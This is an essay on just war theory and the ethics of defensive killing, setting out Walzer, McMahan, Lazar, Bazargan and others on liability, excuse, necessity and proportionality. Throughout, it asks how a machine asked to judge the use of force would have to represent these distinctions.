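# Encoding liability and excuse into machine judgments about the use of force

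## Who may be killed in war, and what a machine is asked to judge

Just war theory is the branch of ethics that deals with when a country may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. It lies between pacifism, which holds that nothing could justify the killing that war involves, and the "realist" view that morality does not apply to war. The part of the theory about going to war, *jus ad bellum*, requires above all a just cause, such as defence against aggression. The part about conduct during war, *jus in bello*, centres on discrimination, which requires soldiers to distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else and intentionally attack only the legitimate ones.

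The usual account, in law and in military academies, is that the legitimate targets in war are enemy combatants. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers known as revisionists have argued instead that whether soldiers may kill someone depends on that person's own responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm. On the usual account, a machine that makes judgments about force has to recognise a combatant. On the revisionist account, it would also have to consider what the combatant is fighting for, whether someone forced or deceived him into fighting, and whether he is a child.

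### The orthodox theory

The modern form of the orthodox theory comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer starts from the individual right not to be attacked, so killing in war can be permissible only if the victims have done something to lose that immunity. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017) presents Walzer's two accounts of how soldiers lose it. On the first, a person who threatens me alienates himself from me and from our common humanity. On the second, a soldier who joins the armed forces has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". Both accounts make soldiers liable to attack because they are dangerous, whether or not they are guilty of anything. *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan 2004) explains that "innocent" here means harmless, a sense that goes back to the Latin *nocentes*, those who injure. A civilian who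 cheers the war on from home is therefore innocent in this sense, while a reluctant conscript at the front is not.

If posing a threat makes someone a legitimate target, it doesn't matter whether their side's war is just. Soldiers defending their country and the soldiers invading it threaten each other, so each side may kill the other. Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers, and writes that both have "an equal right to kill". On this view, an invader who attacks only enemy combatants and follows the other rules of conduct does nothing wrong by fighting. The leaders who ordered the invasion are to blame for it.

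The law of war also treats both sides alike. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted the same year Walzer's book was published, requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives. It prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and it gives combatants a right to take part in hostilities whatever cause they serve. The law's reasons for this equal treatment are largely practical, but Walzer wanted to show that it was also morally sound.

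### The victim who fights back

McMahan's counterexample applies the principle to two people outside war. A man tries to murder you, without justification or excuse, and his first attack fails. You rightly believe that he will kill you unless you fight back with lethal force, so you do, and you now pose a threat to him. If posing a threat were enough to make a person lose the right not to be attacked, your attacker could now kill you in self-defence without wronging you. Hobbes accepted that result, but hardly anyone else does. In *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, Barry and Christie report a second version, in which a police officer can stop a murderer in the middle of a killing spree only by shooting him. Opening fire does not make the officer a fair target, and if the murderer shoots and kills the officer first, he commits another wrongful killing.

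Walzer had noticed the difficulty. In his example, a bank robber shoots a guard who is reaching for a gun. Walzer counts this as murder, because a man with no right to rob the bank has no right to defend himself against its defenders. He also grants that aggression is a crime, but he thinks the soldier differs from the robber in having so little choice. The state conscripts him, deceives him and appeals to his patriotism, and he is in no position to judge whether the war is just.

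McMahan has two replies. The first is that soldiers differ. Some could not have known that their cause was unjust, while others could have found out but never tried. Some could not have resisted the pressure to fight, some could have, and some went willingly for discreditable reasons. The second and more important reply is that pressure and ignorance are at best excuses. They may show that we should not blame a soldier for what he does, but not that he was permitted to do it. McMahan does not reject a "subjectivist" account of justification, on which a reasonable false belief can make an act permissible, so that a soldier who reasonably thinks his war is just may fight in it. But he thinks this account would help only a minority of soldiers, because people about to kill strangers have to meet a high standard of care before their beliefs count as reasonable.

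A separate argument for the same conclusion weighs the deaths of bystanders against the good a war achieves. Even the orthodox theory allows soldiers to kill bystanders only where that good is large enough to outweigh the deaths. Lazar asks how many innocent deaths Daesh's capture of Mosul was worth, and answers none. If victory would be an evil, progress towards it cannot outweigh any deaths. McMahan allows a narrow exception for soldiers in an unjust war, who may use force to stop the other side from committing an atrocity, such as an attack on civilians meant to compel surrender, if they cannot prevent it by ending their own war.

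Revisionists conclude that soldiers on the unjust side generally do wrong merely by fighting, even if they obey every rule of conduct. Soldiers on the other side keep their right not to be killed as long as they fight by permissible means. On this view, Allied soldiers landing in Normandy had done nothing to forfeit that right, so the Germans were not morally permitted to shoot at them. McMahan argues that virtually all soldiers on the unjust side are legitimate targets because virtually all of them bear some responsibility for the unjust threat they pose. Responsibility is one of several competing criteria, and it does not match the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Lazar observes that bin Laden, in his villa in Abbottabad, could threaten nobody in person but may still have been responsible for many threats.

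None of this is settled. Lazar thinks the objections to Walzer's arguments succeed, but he also thinks the revisionist view gives civilians too little protection. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war defends a moderate version of combatant equality, on which either side's killing of soldiers who have kept their rights can sometimes be the lesser evil. His survey *Just War Theory* describes most revisionists as moral revisionists only, who would leave the law of war in place but deny that it settles what a soldier ought to do.

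### Liability, excuse and the limits on force

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) defines a person as *liable* to be killed if he has acted in such a way that killing him would neither wrong him nor violate his rights. A murderer whose victim fights back is an example. Liability is different from *desert*. If a person deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody's safety depends on it. Someone who wants to hang a war criminal ten years after the war, when he can hurt no one, is making a claim about desert. Liability implies no such reason, but it bears on who should suffer harm when someone has to.

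An *unjust threat* is a threat of harm to a person who is not liable to that harm. A murderer who attacks you poses an unjust threat, but you do not pose one by fighting back, because he is liable to the harm you threaten.

A *justification* is a fact that makes an act permissible, as a murderer's attack on you makes your use of force permissible. An *excuse* removes or reduces blame for an act that remains wrong. In McMahan's example, a man's car breaks down near a stranger's house. Unknown to him, his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has just escaped from prison and is thought to be hiding nearby. When he knocks to ask for a telephone, the resident mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The mistake is reasonable, so the resident is not to blame, but the attack is still wrong because the driver has done nothing to lose his right to life. In this debate, the resident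 is called *responsible* for the threat, having acted voluntarily and as a moral agent, but not *culpable*, because culpability also requires blame.

Two further limits apply even to force against someone who is liable. One is *necessity*, which requires the defender to choose the least harmful of the available ways to avert the threat. If breaking an attacker's arm would stop him, killing him is unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) adds that harm to a liable person counts for less in the comparison than harm to anyone else, and that a karate blow is not "available" to a defender who never learned karate. The odds matter too. If killing the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance, killing probably passes the test. If breaking his arm has a 70 per cent chance, killing may well fail it.

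*Proportionality* requires that the harm not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves. A woman who can avoid a slap only by killing her assailant has to accept the slap. McMahan divides the requirement in two. Narrow proportionality limits what a defender may do to people who are liable to some harm, and wide proportionality limits the harm to people who are not. A man who throws a grenade at his attacker and also injures a passer-by has to satisfy the narrow test for the attacker and the much stricter wide test for the passer-by. A *lesser-evil justification* could justify the passer-by's injury. The usual example is a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Because the one person keeps his right not to be killed, saving slightly more lives than the diversion takes would not be enough to justify it.

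Proportionality also explains how liability can come in degrees even though a soldier either shoots or holds fire. McMahan's essay *Child Soldiers* compares two combatants in the same unjust war, one highly responsible for the threat he poses and the other only minimally responsible. An aim important enough to justify attacking the first might not justify attacking the second. Opponents might also owe it to the second to accept some extra risk to themselves in order to hurt him less. A person's degree of liability is the severity of what others may do to him without wronging him. Philosophers disagree about whether excuses reduce liability. Jonathan Quong, whose objection the encyclopedia reports, imagines two muggers who threaten the same violence, one of them under mild coercion. He finds it hard to believe that a victim may use more force against the uncoerced mugger.

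### Three roles for a machine

A machine could make judgments of this kind in at least three roles. One is as an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. No treaty yet sets specific rules for such weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 a review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to open negotiations on legal rules, because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The states instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open. In an autonomous weapon, the machine's judgment and the attack are practically the same event, and the machine works only from the facts its sensors and instructions supply.

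A system can also advise a human commander. It might propose targets, rank them, or estimate how many bystanders an attack would kill. The commander can ask for more evidence or refuse, at least if he has time and the system has not already narrowed what he looks at.

A general AI model has the third role when someone asks it for a moral judgment about force. The user may be a student with a thought experiment or an officer with a real decision to make. The user usually supplies the facts in the question, as a philosopher does in an example, so the model does not have to discover who was drugged or deceived. This makes the role the clearest test of whether a machine can apply the distinctions at all, but also the least informative about how it would do when nobody supplies those facts.

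The roles differ in how serious an error would be and in who could catch it. But for each role, somebody has to decide whether the machine should apply moral liability or keep to the categories of the law of war, and choose a criterion of liability. The machine's designers have to write the conditions down or train it on examples. The machine also needs a policy for facts about a person that it cannot establish, and another for cases where thoughtful people agree on all the facts but disagree about the answer.

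### What the judgment would have to track

McMahan's fullest list of the relevant facts appears in a reply to critics, McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*. Whether a person is liable, and to how much, depends among other things on:

- the expected wrongful harm, meaning its size multiplied by its probability
- how much the person contributes causally to it
- whether the harm is foreseeable, and whether the person brings it about intentionally, recklessly or negligently
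- how far any excuses reduce the person's responsibility
- whether other people are more responsible, and by how much
- how far harming this person would reduce the expected harm

The list gives no weights, so a designer would have to find some. Its last two items concern other people and what force against this person would achieve, so a soldier's liability can change without his doing anything. A person is liable to a particular harm, as a means of averting a particular threat. *Duty and Liability* (2012), by the philosopher Victor Tadros, accordingly lists necessity and proportionality among McMahan's conditions for liability itself. Others treat necessity as a separate limit. Suppose a gunman has chased his victim to a cliff edge, and the victim could either shoot him or escape safely by parachute. Both camps agree that shooting would be wrong, but for McMahan the gunman is not liable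 to be shot, and for his opponents he may well be. A machine could ignore this difference when deciding whether to fire, but not when asked whether shooting would wrong the gunman.

One way to check such a judgment is to compare cases that differ in one respect. Suppose a soldier is about to fire on a village in an unjust war. If liability depends on responsibility, the verdict on his liability should change when we add that someone has drugged him so that he has no control over what he does. It should not change if the only difference is his name or the language he speaks. A machine can fail by overlooking a fact that matters or by responding to one that does not. It can also adjust its verdict in the right direction but by the wrong amount, for instance by treating mild pressure from an officer as though it were the drug. Philosophers disagree about which facts matter, so someone has to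 settle on an answer, at least provisionally, before the machine can be checked. Can a person's degree of liability be specified so that a machine's judgment changes when, and only when, the morally relevant facts change?

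## What makes a person liable to defensive killing

Specifying a person's degree of liability requires first deciding what liability depends on. McMahan's 2005 paper compares three criteria. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a person is liable to be killed if he will otherwise violate someone's right not to be killed. Others, including the legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan, require that he be culpable for an unjust threat. McMahan and the philosopher Michael Otsuka think being responsible for such a threat is enough, even if the person is not to blame.

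Three examples show how these views differ. In one, a frightened resident reasonably mistakes a murderer's innocent twin for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The twin can save himself only by killing the resident.

Another example is McMahan's conscientious driver, who maintains his car well and drives carefully. One day freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian. She has the means to blow it up with him inside, and she will die unless she does.

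The last is the tactical bomber, who is fighting in a just war and has orders to destroy a military facility on the enemy's border. The explosion will also kill innocent civilians just across the border, in a neutral country. He does not intend their deaths, and the raid is important enough to make them proportionate, so he is justified in dropping the bomb. The civilians learn that he is coming too late to flee, but they could shoot him down with an anti-aircraft gun.

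### Violating a right

Thomson's criterion concerns what one person is about to do to another, whatever his state of mind. The resident is about to violate the twin's right not to be killed, so he has no right that the twin not kill him. His mistake clears him of blame, but he is still liable to be killed. The driver is liable for the same reason. Most people agree that the twin may defend himself, and the criterion explains why. A machine applying it would need to know only what a person was about to do and whether the victim had a right against it, and nothing about the person's beliefs or choices.

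Critics object that Thomson's criterion does not require agency. It makes a man liable even if a villain has just pushed him off a cliff onto somebody below, but they argue that a falling man no more violates a right than a falling boulder does.

The bomber raises a different problem. In McMahan's usage, a person *infringes* a right when he is justified in doing what it forbids, and *violates* it when he is not. The bomber is justified, so he will only infringe the civilians' rights. On the usual assumption that nobody loses rights by acting justifiably, he keeps his right not to be killed, and the civilians may not shoot him down. McMahan finds this hard to believe, unless the raid is so important that they have a duty to sacrifice themselves for it. A defender of the criterion cannot reply that the civilians' lives outweigh the bomber's right, because if the raid is proportionate, its failure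 would be worse, impartially considered, than their deaths.

She could instead say that threatening even to infringe a right is enough to lose one's own. But then the bomber would have no right to defend himself against the civilians, yet McMahan thinks he may kill them before they fire. It is hard to see how each side could have a right to kill the other if neither had a right not to be killed.

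### Culpability for an unjust threat

If liability requires culpability, none of the three is liable, because the resident made a reasonable mistake, the driver took every precaution, and the bomber acted rightly. The twin and the pedestrian then seem to have to let themselves die, unless they have a permission to kill that does not rest on liability. Yet most people believe that both may defend themselves.

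McMahan also asks whether culpability could be enough for liability without a threat. Suppose a villain who means to kill you points a gun at you and starts to squeeze the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is empty, so he poses no threat. He is still as culpable as any murderer, and it isn't obvious that you would wrong him by shooting first. A defender of the culpability criterion could extend it to cover culpable attempts.

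McMahan uses a hypothetical case to test whether liability can extend to someone who poses no actual threat. You have secretly emptied a villain's gun, and he is pulling the trigger in frustration when a second villain takes aim at you from a basement window. You can block the second villain's line of fire only by shooting the first, so that his body falls in the way. McMahan's intuition is that you may shoot him, though he says not everyone shares it. But if liability doesn't require an actual threat, McMahan does not know where to draw the line between this case and others in which the first villain had checked his gun, found it empty and given up, had made his attempt a month ago, or was a murderer whom nobody had ever punished.

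He ultimately keeps causation as a necessary condition for liability, using an example of two drivers. Both choose to drive and so impose the same small risk on other people. One car goes out of control and threatens the other driver. Most people think that only the driver of the out-of-control car is liable, although both made the same choice. If this is right, imposing a risk is not sufficient for liability, and neither is wishing someone dead. A machine that ranked people by how hostile their intentions were would therefore not be measuring liability.

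### Responsibility for an unjust threat

Under McMahan's own criterion, a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and has no objective justification for the act that creates it. "Objective" here means judged by the facts, including those the agent could not have known. Later writers use two terms from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it is wrong given all the relevant facts, and wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong were the facts as the evidence suggests. The driver's trip is permissible relative to his evidence but wrong relative to the facts, because nobody may drive a car that is about to kill a pedestrian.

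On McMahan's view, the driver is liable because he chose to drive a heavy car for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. The pedestrian could also have prevented the conflict, by staying at home, but she imposed no comparable risk on him. McMahan concedes that this difference has little moral weight, but one of them must bear all the harm, and he thinks it fairer that the driver should. If the harm could be shared, so that the pedestrian could save herself by injuring the driver and accepting a minor injury of her own, she might have to do so, and killing him might wrong him.

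The resident is also liable, though McMahan is less sure of this. If the resident has practically no chance of discovering in time that the man at the door is innocent, McMahan thinks the resident may come closer than the driver to escaping liability, though he expects most people to find that implausible. The resident seems to remain liable because he knows he is threatening someone, and so has to make sure the threat is not unjust. Someone who presses a button on his phone, unaware that a villain has wired it to a bomb, doesn't know he is threatening anyone.

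In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Saba Bazargan (2016) reverses McMahan's ranking. Bazargan argues that the resident is liable to more severe harm than the driver, because shooting somebody on purpose is a much greater moral risk than driving to the cinema. Both agree that responsibility is the basis of liability and that it comes in degrees, but McMahan focuses on how easily the agent could have found out the truth, and Bazargan on how great a moral risk the agent took. A designer who adopted their shared criterion would still have to choose between these rankings.

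The bomber is not liable, because he acts with objective justification. McMahan nevertheless thinks the civilians may shoot him down, because people may sometimes defend themselves against being wronged even when the act that would wrong them is justified. Killing the bomber would wrong him too, so he may defend himself against them. Outsiders have to stay neutral, since they may not kill a man to stop him doing what he is justified in doing. Whether someone may shoot at the bomber therefore depends on who is shooting, so a machine could not work it out from a description of the bomber alone.

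Defenders of the culpability criterion are tempted to apply this solution to the driver too. The pedestrian could kill him because he would otherwise wrong her, and he could fight back because he is not liable. McMahan objects that the driver, unlike the bomber, has no positive justification for what he is about to do. It would be unjust for him to expose the pedestrian to a risk and then kill her to stop her defending herself. Still, McMahan does not claim that the driver's case proves his theory, because most of us have only "weak or doubtful intuitions" about it.

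In a harder variant, an ambulance driver on the way to an accident loses control in the same way. McMahan's criterion seems to make him liable too, although he had an excellent reason to drive. McMahan replies that reasons for driving lie on a spectrum. If the ambulance driver's reason protects him, so might the reasons of a father taking his child to the doctor, a man taking his sick dog to the vet, or a philosopher on the way to give a paper about defensive killing. McMahan finds no principled way to separate the reasons that protect a driver from those that don't, and adds that defenders usually have no reliable information about why the other person was driving.

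The criterion also needs an account of how far back responsibility goes. A murderer's mother made a voluntary choice that eventually led to his victim's death, but nobody thinks she is liable for it. An official who devised specious legal arguments for torture seems liable to defensive harm by an innocent suspect, even though someone else will carry out the torture. McMahan says that the causal connection is of the right sort in the official's case and not in the mother's, but he does not try to define the right sort. Someone writing the criterion for a machine would have to define it, particularly for use in war, where almost everyone's work contributes to what the army does.

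### McMahan's four conditions

McMahan developed his view at length in his book *Killing in War* (2009). As *Duty and Liability* summarises it, a person is liable to be killed to avert a threat only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The threat, if realised, will wrongfully harm someone else.
2. The person bears responsibility for it.
3. Nothing short of killing the person will avert it.
4. Killing the person is a proportionate response.

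Tadros does not dispute that the threat must be unjust, but he thinks the responsibility condition is too strict, because people can be liable to bear burdens they have done nothing to bring on themselves. For example, people whose income passes a certain level are liable to a higher rate of tax, even if they could not have foreseen earning so much. On his view, a person is typically liable to a harm because they have an enforceable duty to bear it. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond and you can save her, but you would lose a finger. Tadros thinks that you must save her, and that if you refuse, someone else may throw you in so that she can clamber out. He thinks they may also throw you in if you are lying unconscious beside the pond and so have not refused.

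Tadros extends this to killing. In one of his cases, a tiger is chasing five people and will kill them all unless one of them stops to fight it. They draw lots fairly, and Bertha loses. Tadros argues that Bertha now has a duty to stop, and that if she runs, the others may throw her to the tiger, even though she is not responsible for any threat. In another case, Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne. The hit men arrive together, and because of where everyone is standing, Wayne can shield himself from Fred's man only with Evelyn, and from Evelyn's man only with Fred. If people were liable to be harmed only to avert threats they had created, it would be wrong for Wayne to use either of them.

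This disagreement is partly about the word "liable", which McMahan uses for people who have forfeited a right and Tadros uses for anyone who lacks the right, for whatever reason. If we keep McMahan's usage, Bertha is not liable, even if Tadros is right about what the others may do to her. But this does not settle the cases of Evelyn and Fred. Both have acted wickedly, and they escape liability only because McMahan's second condition ties each person's liability so closely to a particular threat. A system that applied this condition strictly would direct Wayne to let himself be shot, unless it also applied some further principle.

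### Permissible risks and partial liability

The resident and the driver are both *minimally responsible threats*. *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014) defines such a person as someone who knowingly imposes a small but non-negligible risk of wrongful harm, whose evidence justifies her in thinking that she may do so, and who is unlucky. Can someone lose the right to life in this way?

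Ferzan and the philosopher David Rodin think it unfair to hold the driver liable, since he has met every moral requirement. Jonathan Quong argues that careful driving poses a very small risk to any one person and benefits everybody, including people who never drive, so pedestrians cannot reasonably demand that careful people stay off the roads. If the moral permission to drive already takes pedestrians' interests into account, he argues, it is unreasonable to hold individual drivers liable when the permitted risk turns into an accident. Quong does consider the resident liable, because the resident treats the man at the door as having fewer rights than he has. The attack would be permissible only if the man had lost his right not to be attacked, and he hasn't.

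One reply is that Quong's reasoning protects the resident too, since no one could reasonably demand that he not defend himself against a man who, on all the evidence, is about to murder him. Another is that even if the pedestrian cannot demand that the driver stay at home, she can still demand that he bear the harm if his outing goes wrong.

Bazargan answers the charge of unfairness with an example from the law. A walker in a remote area, injured through no fault of her own and bleeding badly, breaks into an empty cabin for bandages and a telephone. She acts permissibly even relative to the facts, yet she owes the owner for the window and the supplies. So acting permissibly does not always cancel liability. Owing compensation is obviously different from being liable to be killed, but Bazargan replies that critics have not shown why blame should be necessary for liability to be killed when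 it is not necessary for liability to pay. This defeats one argument for sparing the driver without proving him liable, and Bazargan claims no more for it. English and American courts would not make such a driver pay even for a pedestrian's injuries. Bazargan attributes this to the perceived social usefulness of driving, since people who keep venomous snakes or transport volatile materials do have to pay for accidents that they took every care to avoid.

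McMahan and Bazargan disagree about how much harm the driver is liable to. McMahan holds that the pedestrian may kill him without wronging him if nothing less will save her. Bazargan thinks such slight responsibility cannot justify so much liability, and proposes a formula. It multiplies the harm a person threatens by her percentage of responsibility for it, and she is liable to no more than she would be if she were fully responsible for a harm of that reduced size. Suppose the driver is 5 per cent responsible for a lethal threat, and 5 per cent of a death is about as bad as a broken wrist. He is then liable to whatever we could do to someone culpably trying to break a wrist, which presumably does not include killing him. Under this formula, a minimally responsible person can still be liable to be killed if she threatens enough people. A careful haulier who is 5 per cent responsible for an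 explosion that threatens to kill twenty people is liable to as much harm as someone fully responsible for threatening one life, and so is liable to be killed.

Bazargan still thinks that the pedestrian may kill the driver. The driver's partial liability covers some of the harm, and a lesser-evil justification has to cover the rest. Bazargan's own figures show how difficult this is:

- Suppose full culpability makes a person liable to ten times as much harm as blameless responsibility would. The driver is then liable to 50 per cent of the harm he threatens (5 per cent times ten).
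- If the pedestrian would lose 60 years of life, the driver is liable to a loss equivalent to 30. Killing him takes roughly another 30, to which he is not liable.
- Suppose also that a lesser-evil justification has to prevent ten times as much harm as it inflicts. Killing the driver would have to save 300 years of life, and it saves 60.

To close the gap, Bazargan counts harm to the driver for less than the same harm to the pedestrian, because the driver is partly responsible for the fact that one of them must die. He does not say how large this discount should be. On the figures above, the driver's 30 years would have to count as no more than six, a discount of at least 80 per cent, which is a lot for someone with only 5 per cent of the responsibility. The percentages are only illustrations, but a machine that used the formula would need real ones. Bazargan thinks we could measure responsibility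 only in steps of perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, and one such step is at least as large as the driver's entire share.

The proposal does better when there are several drivers. If ten conscientious drivers independently lose control and threaten the same pedestrian, almost everyone thinks she may not kill all ten to save herself. It's hard to see why their number should matter if each driver is simply liable. On the proposal, each killing infringes a right, and the infringements add up until killing the drivers is no longer the lesser evil. The proposal also explains why we might owe compensation to a dead driver's estate. And it is compatible with letting the driver fight back, whereas McMahan thinks he may not.

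In his 2011 reply to critics, McMahan offers a different explanation of why numbers matter. It would have been more just to divide the burden between the driver and the pedestrian, so killing the driver leaves a moral "remainder", and enough remainders may outweigh the pedestrian's claim to defend herself. Killing a culpable attacker leaves no remainder, so she may kill a thousand such attackers. Bazargan objects that McMahan is not entitled to this explanation, because if the driver is liable to the whole harm, he can complain about his luck but not about the pedestrian. McMahan can keep the remainder, but only by rejecting the usual assumption that we never owe people compensation for harms to which they were liable. He suggests that we may sometimes owe it.

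### The responsibility dilemma

In a war there may be thousands of people in something like the driver's position, each slightly responsible for an unjust threat and hardly to blame for it. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, argues that McMahan's criterion cannot deal with them. The argument has six steps:

1. If responsibility for an unjust threat makes people liable to be killed, there must be some threshold that their responsibility has to reach.
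2. Many soldiers on the unjust side of a war bear only slight responsibility, because they contribute little to the threat or have good excuses.
3. Their opponents cannot tell which enemy soldiers these are.
4. So if the threshold is high, an army with a just cause cannot fight without intentionally killing many people who are not liable. A just war might be possible in theory, but in practice we would have to be pacifists.
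5. Many civilians on the unjust side are as responsible as its less responsible soldiers.
6. So if the threshold is low enough to make nearly all the soldiers liable, it makes many civilians liable as well, and the way is open to total war.

For the second step, Lazar cites the American general S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. Other researchers have criticised Marshall's methods, but Lazar thinks later work supports the basic finding. Lazar also points to cooks, medics and mechanics. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 and carries between 60 and 80 aircraft, so very few people on board directly threaten anyone. Civilians pay for the war, vote for the government that wages it and bring up the soldiers who fight it. A mathematics teacher may have taught a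 gunner skills that the gunner now needs.

McMahan once required culpability for liability, and conceded that this might make just wars impossible in practice. He later lowered the threshold to responsibility. Lazar objects that McMahan lowered it only for soldiers. For civilians, McMahan says that liability to be killed generally requires a high degree of responsibility. But if a slight difference in responsibility can make the driver liable rather than the pedestrian, because a life is at stake and the harm cannot be divided, it should also make a taxpayer on the unjust side liable rather than a soldier on the just side.

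Lazar argues against minimal responsibility as a basis for liability by working out what it could permit. Country A attacks country B. B can win a conventional war at the cost of 20,000 of its own soldiers and civilians, or it can destroy A's economic, political and social institutions, killing 90,000 of A's civilians and losing none of its own people. Of the 90,000, 72,000 are adults whom we presume liable and 18,000 are children. If harm to liable people does not count against an attack, B should choose the massacre, because the 18,000 children killed are fewer than the 20,000 people B would lose in a conventional war.

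### McMahan's defence of the middle position

McMahan replies that most soldiers on the unjust side are liable and most civilians are not. He does not claim that every soldier is, since liability depends on what people do, not on which organisation they belong to. But even a soldier who never fires has gone armed into a war zone, prepared to kill rather than let the enemy kill him or his comrades. He has greatly increased the risk to people who are not liable, and it is luck if he never has to kill. Planes cannot fly without their ground crews, and most support troops have trained to fight if necessary. Excuses may reduce how much harm these soldiers are liable to, but they do not remove liability, because liability does not require blame.

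Civilians add almost nothing to the risk. One vote rarely changes an election, and a failure to protest causes nothing. Taxes are compulsory, and people are justified in paying them because the money funds many worthwhile things. McMahan compares the difference between civilians and soldiers to the difference between ordinary motorists and a driver who is trying to run you over.

McMahan also considers how killing civilians would help to stop a threat. Shooting a soldier removes a threat directly, but killing a taxpayer usually helps only by frightening others into surrender, and he thinks that using someone in this way may require real culpability on her part. This is a good answer to a campaign of terror, but it applies less clearly to Lazar's example, in which the attack could also cripple A's ability to fight. McMahan discusses an extreme case in which killing every civilian who contributes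 would force the army to stop. There he relies on how small each contribution is and on the remainders that Bazargan says he cannot have.

Tadros suggests that civilians who have innocently contributed to an unjust state, and benefited from it, may have a stronger duty than outsiders to avert the threat it poses. This duty would not make them liable to be killed, but an army on the just side could give their deaths less weight when those deaths are side effects of an attack on soldiers.

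Soldiers cannot tell which of their enemies are liable. McMahan supposes a war in which about 95 per cent of the soldiers on the unjust side are liable and their opponents reasonably believe this. Relative to the evidence, it may then be permissible for those opponents to shoot an enemy soldier they know nothing else about. He treats the deaths of the other 5 per cent much like civilian deaths that an attack foreseeably causes. In one hypothetical case, a helicopter crew shoots 100 people in enemy uniform, one at a time. One of them is a civilian whom the soldiers have forced to wear the uniform. McMahan argues that the crew have not broken the rule against intentionally killing the innocent, because their mistake about the civilian's identity was reasonable. Lazar had already rejected a version of this argument. He argued that if a soldier aims at a man's head and pulls the trigger, hoping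 to kill or disable him, on any ordinary understanding he intends to kill that man, whether or not the man turns out to be liable.

The 95 per cent figure is an assumption, plausible only if the threshold of responsibility is low. But at a low threshold, responsibility no longer separates soldiers from civilians, and McMahan's case for sparing civilians depends on how much each person contributes and what killing them would achieve. A machine applying his view would need those two facts as well as a measure of responsibility. A machine given only the uniform and the 95 per cent figure would treat all the soldiers on one side alike, as the orthodox theory treats all the soldiers on both sides.

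## Threats posed by people who are not responsible for them

A soldier's uniform does not show how responsible he is for the threat he poses, and often his behaviour doesn't either. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines you standing in a meadow when a truck heads towards you and turns whenever you turn. The driver has long hated you. You cannot outrun the truck, but you happen to have an anti-tank gun. In a second case, the driver is not at fault, because a villain has just injected him with a drug that has made him temporarily insane. A camera above the meadow would record the same scene in both cases. But if liability requires responsibility for an unjust threat, as McMahan holds, only the driver who hates you is liable to be killed.

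The drugged driver is a *nonresponsible threat*, someone who poses an unjust threat but is in no way responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Otsuka's test, under which a person is responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that they are dangerous. The drugged driver is not of sound mind. A man blown off a roof by the wind has no control over where he lands. The man whose phone is wired to a bomb is sane and presses the button freely, but does not know that this is dangerous.

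A designer could easily write down the conditions for responsibility, but would need to set a threshold for awareness of risk. McMahan says the user of a rigged phone is not responsible because making a call, unlike driving, is not a kind of activity that puts others at risk. The encyclopedia objects that a phone could be rigged, though this is much less likely than a car going out of control. The difference between the phone user and the careful driver then looks like one of degree, yet McMahan holds that only the driver is liable to be killed.

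### Posing a threat without being responsible for it

In Thomson's best-known example, the only aggressor is a villain in the background. You are lying on your deck below a cliff, and the villain pushes a fat man off the top. If the man lands on you, you will die and he will survive, because you will have cushioned his fall. You can save yourself only by shifting your awning, which will deflect him onto the road below. Thomson thinks you may do this, just as you may blow up the drugged driver's truck. She rejects the suggestion that you would merely have an excuse, a suggestion she calls "excessively high-minded" in the driver's case. McMahan changes the example so that you impale the man on a sun umbrella, because some philosophers would say that deflecting him only lets him die. Most people think you may save yourself even then.

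Unlike the falling man, the drugged attacker in *Child Soldiers* acts. A villain slips a drug into his drink that destroys his self-control and briefly makes him do whatever anyone tells him to. The villain tells him to kill an innocent woman, and he sets out to do it. By then he has stopped taking instructions, so the villain cannot call him back. The woman can save herself by killing either the villain or the attacker.

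Almost everyone would say that she should kill the villain, or at least that she should kill him rather than the drugged man. In an ordinary attack, the same person poses the threat and is responsible for it, so it's hard to tell which fact makes him liable. Here the drugged man poses the threat but the villain is responsible for it, and responsibility seems to matter more. This does not show that the drugged man isn't liable, since both might be liable and the villain more so. McMahan makes the stronger claim that merely posing an unjust threat does not make anyone liable at all, and he needs another argument for that.

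### The equivalence argument

Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, and McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, independently compared such people with innocent bystanders. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to kill an innocent bystander to save your own life.
2. A nonresponsible threat differs from an innocent bystander only in causal position.
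3. A difference in causal position alone cannot take away a person's right not to be killed.
4. So a nonresponsible threat keeps that right, and nobody may kill him on the ground that he is liable.

If killing him would save only one life, it is not the lesser evil either, and Otsuka and McMahan conclude that it is normally wrong.

"Causal position" means where a person happens to stand in the chain of events. Harm will reach you through the falling man, whereas you could stop the harm by using a bystander's body as a shield, but neither of them chose to be there.

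McMahan's 1994 paper supports the comparison with an example. Two miners are trapped by a collapsed shaft, with too little air for both to survive until rescuers arrive. One of them has a small oxygen tank. If he caused the collapse on purpose, the other may kill him by taking it. If he caused it by pure accident, most people would condemn taking the tank, because he is now an innocent bystander. But he differs from someone who is innocently attacking you only in that his harmful act is in the past. McMahan thinks this difference is too slight to make one killing right and the other wrong.

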